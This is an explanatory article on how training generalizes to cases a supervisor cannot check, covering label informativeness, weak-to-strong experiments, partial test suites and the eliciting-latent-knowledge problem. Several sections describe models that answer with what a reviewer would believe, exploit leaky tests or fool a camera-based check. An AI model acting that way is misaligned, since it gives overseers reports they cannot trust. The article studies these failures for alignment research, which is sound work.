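# Why training constrains an AI model only where its supervisor's judgments are informative

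## Training by a supervisor who can judge only some cases

Developers shape an AI model's behavior largely by training it on judgments. A supervisor, which can be a person, another (often weaker) model, or an automatic test, marks an answer right or wrong, grades an output, or picks the better of two outputs. Training then adjusts the model, called the student, so that its later outputs fit these judgments more closely. Each of these judgments is called a label.

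A supervisor can tell right answers from wrong ones in only some cases. In the rest, the supervisor would give a right answer the same label as a wrong one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have long worried about what a model learns to do in those cases. A common argument is that training corrects a model only where its supervisor can judge, and that good behavior there is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

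Suppose a company wants a model that reads a snippet of code and answers whether it is safe to run. A reviewer goes through 100 snippets to label them "safe" or "unsafe", but can judge only 80 of them. For the other 20, the reviewer may guess, write "safe" out of routine or leave the label blank, and the result is unrelated to whether the code is safe. The 80 are checkable cases for this reviewer, and the 20 are uncheckable. The model may be a better judge of code than the reviewer.

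### From labels to behavior

A language model usually has a great deal of knowledge before this stage begins. During pretraining, it learned to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, including computer code, and no reviewer's judgments limited what it could learn. The labels come later, in post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides post-training into learning from example answers, from preferences, and from rewards that a program can verify.

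When training uses example answers, the student sees a case with its label and gives a probability to each possible answer. The training loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and training reduces it. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the label. Suppose the student puts 90% on "unsafe". If the reviewer wrote "unsafe", the loss on that snippet is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the reviewer wrote "safe", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The training software calculates small changes to the model's weights (its internal numbers) that would reduce the average loss, makes them, and moves on to the next batch of snippets. The loss formula uses the student's probability and the reviewer's label but has no term for whether the code is actually safe.

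Preferences work in a similar way, with one more stage. For many tasks people find it hard to write the ideal answer but easy to say which of two answers they like better. Developers collect such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. In the standard version, which Lambert sets out in full, the probability that a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and the loss is

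loss = −ln σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected output), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who made the comparisons never see most of the outputs that the reward model scores, so the language model is trained on predictions of what they would have preferred. Lambert calls this signal a proxy at best.

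Where a program can check the answer, developers can drop the reward model. The student tries a mathematics problem several times, a checker compares each attempt with the known result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For programming problems, the checker can be a set of tests. Lambert points out that the student learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because the rewards do not differ. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A set of tests is also a supervisor that can check only some cases, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

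### New cases

A student that merely memorized its 100 labels would be useless to the company, which wants it to generalize, that is, to give good answers on snippets outside the training set. The standard test is to set some labeled cases aside, train on the rest, and measure the loss on the cases set aside. A student that does well on the training cases but badly on the others has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental features of the training examples. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the losses on the two sets of cases will be close, and the usual results assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

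Generalization of this kind is common. Lambert calls it remarkable that training on a fixed set of checkable problems improves a model on questions, and in some domains, that were not in its training. But a held-out test compares the student's answers with labels, and in the example those labels come from the same reviewer. The test can show that the student does well on new snippets the reviewer can judge, but on new snippets the reviewer can't judge, it measures agreement with labels unrelated to safety. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a skill carries over from checkable to uncheckable cases.

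### Why a supervisor may be unable to judge

Sometimes a reviewer cannot judge a case because they cannot see the facts that decide it. For example, a code snippet may download a file from a server and run it. Whether this is safe depends on what the server will send, which the reviewer cannot see. The same problem can arise with questions about the model itself. A reviewer who asks a model whether it is reporting what it takes to be true can read the reply, but not the internal state that determines whether the reply is honest.

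In other cases the reviewer can see everything but cannot follow it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably say whether the code did what the user asked, or whether it was dangerous to execute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, single out research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria does not by itself make a task hard to judge, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even though nobody can state exact criteria for it. People are less reliable at judging what a body of experiments implies. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying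 ether for which they had no good evidence.

Reviewers could judge some other cases but don't, because checking takes too much effort. Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, ran an online experiment in which 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code that contained vulnerabilities. Simply asking them to concentrate on security made detection eight times as likely, and adding a checklist brought no significant further gain. So reviewers could find at least some of the flaws they miss if they looked harder. That takes time, though, and *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports the complaint that manual review can be impractical because it may take several people to find a single vulnerability.

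The effort of checking code matters more as models write more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of strain in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% on changes with detectable AI use. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected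 AI use, much as before. The figures are consistent with people still reviewing changes but giving each line less attention.

A developer can remove some of these obstacles more fully than others. A bigger budget makes some costly cases checkable. Difficult cases may become checkable with a more expert reviewer or with scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work beyond their unaided ability, for instance by breaking a question into easier parts. Cases that depend on hidden facts become checkable only if someone finds a way to observe those facts. Whether a case is checkable therefore depends on the supervisor and the means available.

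The cases a supervisor cannot check are important because people have the most to gain from AI where their own judgment is inadequate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a dependency trap in which people want AI systems to help in domains where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need that same judgment to be confident that the systems are reliable there.

### A weak model in the supervisor's place

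This problem is hard to study directly, because no one can score the student on the 20 snippets if no one can tell which answers are right. In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a way around this. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and used a much larger model as the student. They chose tasks for which the experimenters had the right answers, so they could score the student even on hard cases that the small model could not judge.

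An experiment has three stages.

1. The experimenters train a small pretrained model on right answers. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of cases, mistakes included.
2. They train a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student, and it never sees the right answers.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the right answers, to find out how well a model of that size can do with perfect supervision.

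They then compare all three with the right answers. The weak supervisor's accuracy is the floor and the accuracy of the large model with perfect supervision is the ceiling. The summary figure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For instance, with a floor of 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the figure is 15/30, or 0.5. Zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

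Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute, the amount of calculation that went into them, ranged over seven orders of magnitude. They used three groups of tasks. The first was 22 standard language datasets, on subjects from ethics to sentiment, converted to two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move. The third was predicting which response people had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. This third task comes closest to the way developers train assistants, although the experiments did not go on to train an assistant against the reward model.

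The weak supervisor labels every case. Its errors are systematic, because they depend on the case and come from what a small model cannot do. Burns and colleagues also describe a variant, easy-to-hard generalization, in which the supervisor labels only the cases it can handle and leaves the rest blank. Leaving a case blank avoids the risk that a wrong label will pull the student toward a wrong answer.

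Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in using this setup as a stand-in for human supervision, and both may make the results look better than they should. First, a large model trained on human writing may become very good at predicting what people will think, so it could copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than the students in these experiments copied a small model's. Second, the pretraining text probably contained many of the tasks in some form, written by people who could do them. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out of a model.

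Researchers still build on the design. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small labeled set to train a predictor of which weak labels are reliable. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) addresses how to choose among several weak supervisors, because the most accurate one is not necessarily the best for a given student.

### The argument in five steps

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of several behaviors that fit its labels equally well, such as its architecture, its pretraining or the procedure that adjusts its weights. A competing objective is anything else in training that rewards an answer for a reason other than its correctness. For example, the company might also reward its model for not delaying software releases, which favors the answer "safe" whatever the code does.

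The argument then runs as follows.

1. On some cases the supervisor's labels do not depend on the right answer.
2. On those cases the training loss does not favor right answers over wrong ones.
3. Labels on other cases affect the student's behavior on these only through the way the student extrapolates.
4. So inductive bias and competing objectives set the student's behavior there.
5. So success on checkable cases cannot tell apart two models that differ only on the uncheckable ones.

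In the code example, suppose one model is right about all 100 snippets and another is right about only the 80 that the reviewer can grade. The reviewer gives both models 80 out of 80.

This argument does not imply that a student will do badly on the 20, and it shouldn't, because strong students often outperform the weak supervisors who labeled their training data. It also does not imply which behavior will appear, because the same labels can fit both a model that answers with what it takes to be true and one that answers with what the reviewer would believe. Each of the five steps can be disputed separately, and the sections below examine them in turn.

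## Informative and uninformative judgments

The argument starts from labels that do not depend on the right answer. This phrase needs an exact definition because it loosely describes several failures of supervision that have different effects on a student.

### What makes a label informative

One can treat the reviewer as a noisy communication channel, where the right answer goes in and a label comes out that noise may have changed. For a yes-or-no question, two probabilities describe the channel: the chance that the reviewer writes "safe" when the code is safe, and the chance that the reviewer writes "safe" when it is unsafe. The label is informative if these probabilities differ at all, and uninformative if they are equal, because reading it then gives no reason to change one's mind about the code.

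These probabilities describe a group of cases, since a single snippet is either safe or unsafe and can't show how labels vary with the right answer. Whether the labels are informative can depend on which group is considered. Suppose a reviewer marks every snippet that connects to the internet "unsafe" and everything else "safe". Over the whole codebase, these labels are informative if connected code is more often dangerous than other code. Among the connected snippets alone, every label is "unsafe", so the labels don't distinguish dangerous snippets from harmless ones.

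The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare two supervisors without scoring either. Supervisor A is at least as informative as supervisor B if someone could randomly scramble A's labels, without looking at the right answers, and get labels statistically identical to B's. Blackwell proved that this is possible exactly when A's labels are at least as useful as B's for every decision based on them. An uninformative supervisor ranks at the bottom because someone with a weighted coin and no access to the code could produce equivalent labels.

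For a number, the usual choice is Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the right answer on average. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose half the snippets are safe, and the reviewer's label is the opposite of the right answer with probability η, the flip rate, whichever answer is right. Then

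bits per label = 1 − H(η), where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

| Flip rate η | Bits per label | 1 / (1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | infinite |

Information falls much faster than accuracy. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time provides about 3% of the information of a perfect one. At a flip rate of 0.5, the reviewer judges about half the snippets correctly, but only by chance.

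The last column shows how the number of labels needed grows with the flip rate η. If each "safe" label counts as +1 and each "unsafe" label as −1, the long-run average for code that is in fact safe is 1 − 2η, while the average of n labels varies randomly by about 1/√n. The long-run average is large compared with this variation only when n is several times 1/(1 − 2η)². Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance that a majority of n independent labels is wrong is at most e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2). To keep that chance below 1%, 15 labels are enough at a flip rate of 0.1, and 231 at a flip rate of 0.4. The same calculation applies to a student choosing between a right rule and a wrong one that disagree on n snippets. It assumes that the mistakes are independent, so it doesn't apply to mistakes caused by a blind spot that all the reviewers share, which more labels from them won't correct.

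Later processing of the labels cannot add information about the right answer, a principle called the data processing inequality. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses it to show that a model's output cannot contain more information about the intended answer than its input does. Similarly, averaging coin-flip labels, or fitting a reward model to them, does not turn them into evidence about code. The limit does not apply to what the student already knows from pretraining.

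### Accuracy is a different property

A reviewer can be accurate but uninformative. If 95 of 100 snippets are safe and the reviewer labels all 100 "safe", the labels are 95% accurate but provide zero bits of information about which snippets are safe.

A reviewer can also be informative while usually being wrong. A flip rate of 0.9 gives 0.53 bits per label, the same as a flip rate of 0.1. A developer who knows that the reviewer is wrong 90% of the time can reverse every label, which makes 90% of them correct.

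Ordinary training does not make that correction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with a grader that makes mistakes. It summarizes the grader by Youden's index, J, which is the chance that the grader passes a right answer minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. A perfect grader has J = 1, an uninformative one has J = 0, and one that is always wrong has J = −1. If the grader flips its verdicts on right and wrong answers at the same rate η, then J = 1 − 2η.

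Their analysis covers GRPO, a widely used method in which the student attempts the same problem several times and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Let p be the probability that the student gives a wrong answer, and s the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / s) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. A grader that is right 90% of the time has J = 0.8 and one that is wrong 90% of the time has J = −0.8, so two equally informative graders lead to opposite results. Rad and colleagues also trained a small language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on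 problems not used in training rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

The model also predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning but does not change where it ends. This holds only if the student sometimes produces a right answer for training to reinforce and the grader is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. The prediction therefore does not cover a grader that always passes one particular kind of wrong answer.

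Labels can be informative and positively correlated with the truth, yet a student trained on them can still give wrong answers. Suppose a reviewer writes "safe" on 90% of safe snippets and on 60% of unsafe ones. With equal numbers of each, J is 0.3 and a label carries 0.09 bits. But "safe" is the more likely label in both groups, so a student that minimizes its disagreements with the reviewer will answer "safe" every time. Under log loss, a student that can tell the two groups apart would give "safe" a probability of 90% for safe snippets and 60% for unsafe ones. A developer who knew the reviewer's habits could then separate the groups by treating anything under 75% as unsafe. Mutual information therefore measures what someone could learn from the labels, which may be more than a student learns by treating them as correct.

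### Why the loss cannot pick out right answers

The argument's second step says that on uncheckable cases the training loss does not favor right answers over wrong ones. It follows directly from the definition. For any answer the student gives,

expected loss of the answer = sum over possible labels of P(label | right answer) × loss(answer, label).

If the label is uninformative, P(label | right answer) is the same whichever answer is right. The expected loss of answering "safe" is therefore the same whether or not the code is safe, for any loss function and any size of model.

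If the company's reviewer flips a fair coin to label each of the 20 snippets they cannot judge, any answer the student gives on one of those snippets has a 50% chance of disagreeing with the label. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the 20 snippets, and each has an expected 10 disagreements, so answering all 20 correctly matches the labels no better on average than answering all 20 incorrectly. If the labels on the other 80 snippets are correct and the student matches them all, its expected error rate against all 100 labels is 10%, however it answers the 20.

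The exact tie depends on the coin being fair. If the reviewer writes "safe" 70% of the time at random, a student that answers "safe" on k of the 20 snippets can expect 14 − 0.4k disagreements. The student then does best by answering "safe" on all 20, with 6 expected disagreements. But the expected number depends only on how many "safe" answers the student gives, not on which snippets get them. If 12 of the snippets are in fact safe, the correct pattern has 9.2 expected disagreements, and so does any other pattern with 12 "safe" answers.

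These are all expected values, but a real training set contains one particular run of coin flips. Exactly one of the million patterns matches that run, so the training loss favors it, and a large enough student can memorize it. With a fair coin, however, that pattern will agree with the right answers on only about half the snippets, and a second round of labeling would favor a different pattern.

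In reinforcement learning the corresponding result is about the policy gradient, the average direction in which rewarded attempts move the model's weights. After each attempt, the simplest method changes the weights in the direction that makes that attempt more likely, in proportion to its reward. Suppose the student answers "safe" with probability 0.7, and a single number z sets that probability through the function σ from the reward-model formula. An answer of "safe" moves z up in proportion to 0.3 times the reward, and an answer of "unsafe" moves it down in proportion to 0.7 times the reward. If the average reward is c whatever the student answers, the expected movement is

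0.7 × 0.3c − 0.3 × 0.7c = 0.

The same cancellation happens with any number of possible answers, because their probabilities sum to 1 and so can't all increase at once. Individual updates still change the model, but in no consistent direction.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) recounts a report that Qwen-Math models made surprisingly large gains on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards. One explanation is clipping, a common modification that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. Clipping lets the probabilities of already likely words change more, so it might reinforce the model's existing habits, but findings on this conflict. The gains do not contradict the zero-gradient result, which covers only the unmodified method. Since random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, any real improvement must have come from the model's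 existing abilities and the details of the training procedure.

### Blank, random, constant and systematically wrong labels

A reviewer who cannot judge the 20 snippets might do any of several things, and the effects on the student differ.

If the reviewer leaves the snippets blank, they contribute nothing to the loss. The student's behavior on them then depends entirely on how it generalizes from the other 80 and on the rest of its training.

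Under log loss, random labels pull the student toward 50% confidence, because log loss penalizes misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers. If the labels are fair coin flips, a student that puts 50% on "safe" has an expected loss of 0.69 per snippet, while one that puts 90% on either answer has an expected loss of 1.20, whether or not that answer is right. The 50% reflects the reviewer's uncertainty, and the student may still be able to tell safe code from unsafe code. The pull also does little to determine which way the student leans on each snippet. A student at 51% has nearly the same loss as one at exactly 50%, so it could lean toward any of the million patterns with almost no increase in loss. If the reviewer instead grades the student's answers by coin flip in reinforcement learning, even the pull toward 50% disappears.

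This pull toward 50% also requires the student to distinguish the 20 randomly labeled snippets from the other 80. If it cannot, the best-fitting confidence is 90% on every snippet, because 90% of the 100 labels are right on average. If both answers are equally likely, the labels provide an average of 0.8 bits each to someone who knows which 20 are random, but only 0.53 bits to someone who does not.

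Constant labels are just as uninformative but constrain the student far more. Suppose the reviewer writes "safe" on all 20 snippets out of habit, and 12 of them are safe. A student that puts 90% on the right answer every time has an average loss of 0.98, while one that puts 90% on "safe" every time has an average loss of 0.11. Training strongly favors the second student, which is wrong on the 8 unsafe snippets. Measured one snippet at a time, the reviewer's J is 1 on the 12 safe snippets and −1 on the 8 unsafe ones.

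A reviewer's errors are systematic when they depend on some feature of the case. For instance, the reviewer might approve any code snippet with a neat explanatory comment, whatever the code does. A student that learns this pattern can predict the labels almost perfectly and reduce its loss by reproducing the mistakes, so training favors predicting the reviewer's judgments over answering truthfully.

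Such errors can go unnoticed when supervision looks good on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on real test suites that accept too many programs. Overall, the suites still separated right programs from wrong ones, so the average value of J was reassuring. The student also did not increasingly exploit the suites' gaps during training, which is consistent with the theory of Rad and colleagues. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through those gaps went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that were predictable in advance.

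The original claim therefore needs rewording, because uninformative labels can still constrain a student. Constant labels, for example, constrain it tightly. Training pulls a student toward whatever predicts its labels, which is the right answer only where the labels are informative about the right answer and, taken at face value, favor it. The fourth step of the argument also needs amending, because behavior on uncheckable cases depends on inductive bias, competing objectives, and any pattern in the labels that is unrelated to the right answer.

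### A proof that nobody had found

This definition doesn't require a supervisor to be able to produce the right answer. In an extreme example from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer.

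Establishing that the proof was correct took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

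Understanding the proof took longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove. So people could judge the proof almost perfectly even though few could yet follow it and nobody had found one unaided in more than 160 years. This made the case checkable by the definition above. A student trained against such a checker can receive informative rewards on problems far beyond its developers' abilities.

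The checker's verdict, however, is informative only about whether the code proves the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, is harder to confirm because it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond what Mathlib contains. The post also reports that for about 38 of 290 recent OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. If a student in training wrote its own formal statements and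 received a reward for every proof that passed the checker, the rewards would favor statements that are easy to prove over the ones people meant.

The checker itself can wrongly accept a proof, though this happens rarely. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, caused by a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), one of them has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

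Correctness is also only part of what people want from mathematics. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model can predict human judgments, such as votes, prizes and decisions to accept code, from explicit criteria and from the full text. Predictions from explicit criteria fell short of those from the full text by 8–26% in mathematics, depending on the task, and by 8–28% in software engineering. A perfect check of correctness can therefore be uninformative about other qualities that people reward, such as clarity.

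### Tests that can reject but not certify

Most automatic checks, including the usual tests for code, are much weaker than a proof checker. If they reject an answer, that is reliable evidence that it is wrong, but a wrong answer can still pass. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*.

They measured it by having two small language models attempt problems whose answers the experimenters knew. The figures below are for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

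| Check | Problems | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | CodeContests (programming) | 91% | 21% |
| Public tests | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89% | 24% |
| Public tests | TACO (programming) | 88% | 65% |
| Constraint checks | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 35% | 73% |
| The model's search for errors in its own answers | OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 13% | 46% |

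The public tests and constraint checks never rejected a right answer, and about 96% of the answers the model rejected in its own work were wrong.

All of these checks are informative. If a check never rejects a right answer, J is the share of wrong answers it rejects, so it ranges from 0.35 for the logic puzzles to 0.91 for CodeContests. J is about 0.12 for the model checking its own work.

A single number does not show, however, how much rejections and acceptances can differ in what they reveal. Consider an idealized test that never rejects a right answer and catches one wrong answer in eight, applied to answers of which half are right. A rejection proves that the answer is wrong, while an acceptance raises the chance that it is right only from 50% to 53%. The test provides 0.07 bits per judgment on average, almost all of it from the few rejections. That is nearly six times as much as a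 reviewer with the same J who is equally likely to reject a right answer and to accept a wrong one.

Blackwell's comparison does not always rank such a test against an ordinary reviewer, because which one is better can depend on what the developer will do with the labels. Suppose the reviewer mislabels 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A developer who has to call each answer right or wrong does better with the reviewer, who judges 70% of answers correctly, compared with 56% for the test. But a developer who must never throw away a right answer can discard the answers the test rejects, but not those the reviewer rejects.

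How likely an accepted answer is to be right also depends on how often the student is right. The tests caught a similar share of wrong programs on TACO and CodeContests, yet the share of accepted programs that were wrong was about three times as high on TACO, which was much harder for the model. When right answers are scarce, even a test that misses few wrong answers can accept more wrong answers than right ones. With a test that catches 90% of wrong answers, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong if half of all attempts are right, but about 66% are wrong if only 5% are right. A pass is therefore the weakest evidence that an answer is right on the problems where the student most needs correction. The test can also catch a smaller share of wrong answers as training goes on, because the student may learn to produce wrong answers that satisfy its partial checks.

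Xu and colleagues responded by training only on rejections. The student makes 16 attempts at each problem, and their method lowers the probability of those that the check rejects and treats the accepted ones as unlabeled. The size of the correction depends on how many of the 16 passed, and if none did, the method makes no change. On CodeContests, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 41% before training to 50% with this method and 44% with standard GRPO. With a single attempt, GRPO was better, at 37% against 27%. With 512 attempts, GRPO fell slightly below the untrained model, while the rejection-only method reached 67%. With 16 attempts, GRPO did better only on OlympiadBench with the larger model, where the check caught just 9% of wrong answers and so gave the rejection-only method little to learn from.

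These results show that a student can learn a lot from a supervisor that cannot certify any answer as correct. They also make it harder to divide cases into checkable and uncheckable, because one programming problem can involve both informative and uninformative judgments. The tests distinguish a correct program from one that fails them, but they give the same reward to a correct program and to one with a bug they do not cover. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rejections have the same limit, since they show the student what to avoid but do not determine which of the remaining answers should become more likely.

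## Honest answers and answers that match the supervisor's beliefs

A student can match the reviewer's judgments on all 80 checkable snippets and still answer the other 20 in many different ways. Researchers have concentrated on two policies. Under an honest policy, the student answers with what it believes is true, while under a supervisor-predicting policy, it answers with what the reviewer would judge to be true. The two policies give the same answer whenever the student and the reviewer would both judge the snippet correctly. If a snippet has a flaw that the student can detect and the reviewer can't, an honest student answers "unsafe" and a supervisor-predicting student answers "safe".

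### Facts that a model uses but nobody can check

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the problem in 2020 in terms of inaccessible information. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. The model may learn to represent what she is thinking, because that improves its predictions. Developers can check those predictions against what Alice says, but they can't directly check an account of her thoughts.

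Christiano defines information as accessible if someone can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information would supply it too. Without extra training, a model that predicts tomorrow's events well might also predict next month's. It is less likely to describe Alice's thoughts, because it would need additional machinery to put its internal representation of them into words.

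Developers could try to train that machinery by rewarding accounts that are plausible and consistent. But when someone asks whether Alice is happy, the model could instead predict which answer will most please the person training it. A model that predicts people well can already do this, because the prediction is about labels, which developers can observe. Christiano called this the instrumental policy, because the model gives right answers only as a means to a low loss.

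In 2021 Christiano applied the same worry to the most obvious training plan, which is to train a model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it answers the rest honestly. Many of the machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to expected something like this to work once models were capable enough, but many alignment researchers thought the whole approach was hopeless. Before deciding between these views, Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which the plan would fail.

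### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case, in which an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, guards a diamond. Its main component is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage. A sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera would get as good a rating as one that protects the diamond.

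The predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Otherwise it could not forecast the camera's footage after the camera stops showing the room. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenarios that people can label with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

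To specify what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets to make inferences. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as the diamond's location, with arrows showing which variables depend on which, and probabilities attached. Anyone who observes some of the variables can calculate how likely the others are to take each value. The people's net and the predictor's net may contain quite different variables.

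One possible reporter, the direct translator, follows the honest policy by converting the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and works out whether they are in the vault or somewhere else, such as a thief's bag. Another, the human simulator, follows the supervisor-predicting policy. It uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

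| Scenario | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Not in the room | Not in the room |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Not in the room | In the room |

If every training scenario resembles the top two rows, the reporters give identical answers throughout training. Their losses are therefore equal, since the loss depends only on the answer and the label. More scenarios of the same kind would add the same amount to both losses.

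### The effect of one mistake

Suppose there are 1,000 training scenarios, the labels are all correct, and each reporter assigns 99% probability to its answer. Each scenario adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss, so each reporter has a total loss of 10.05.

Suppose that in one scenario a thief swaps the diamond for a good replica, and the labeler is fooled and writes "in the room". The human simulator put 99% on this label, so it still loses only 0.01. The direct translator put 1% on it and loses −ln 0.01, or 4.61. This one label in a thousand raises its total loss to 14.65, 46% higher than the simulator's.

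The mistake has this effect only because it is predictable. If the labeler had understood the scenario but pressed the wrong key, the simulator and the translator would have given that label the same low probability, and both would have had a loss of 4.61.

A single predictable mistake may not decide what the student learns. Suppose something else in training favors the direct translator by 46 units of total loss. About ten predictable mistakes would cancel that advantage. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if 10,000 labels were enough to train an honest reporter, developers could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

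Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce labeling errors. Developers could penalize an answer only when a labeler is confident that another answer is clearly better, so that doubtful cases would not count against honesty. An AI critic could point out how a labeler might be wrong. Developers could also search for the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing scenarios, and recheck them. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat mistakes as the more manageable problem. None of these measures would make training favor honest answers over answers that match the supervisor's beliefs, because both score equally well even when every label is right.

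### Better-informed labelers

Another response is to find a labeler who knows more. The person operating the vault could try to fool an observer and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, but the observer considers only three. If the operator exploits one of the others, the observer will miss the trick. A student that predicts the observer's judgment will then disagree with the operator's label, while an honest student will agree with it.

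But a student could also predict what an extremely careful person would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. Those predictions would fit the operator's labels as well as honest answers would. They would fail only on tricks that depend on facts no person knows, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's memory chips.

Giving the labelers AI assistance has a similar result. They can check more cases, but a model that predicts its supervisor's judgments would then predict the assisted labelers' judgments. This would be harmless if assistance could help people understand everything the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it always could without using too many resources, because training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

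Christiano and colleagues reject a training plan as soon as they can describe a coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely the case is. They do this because a plan that works on today's models could stop working with little warning as models improve. Their counterexamples show that a plan isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Reasons for expecting each policy

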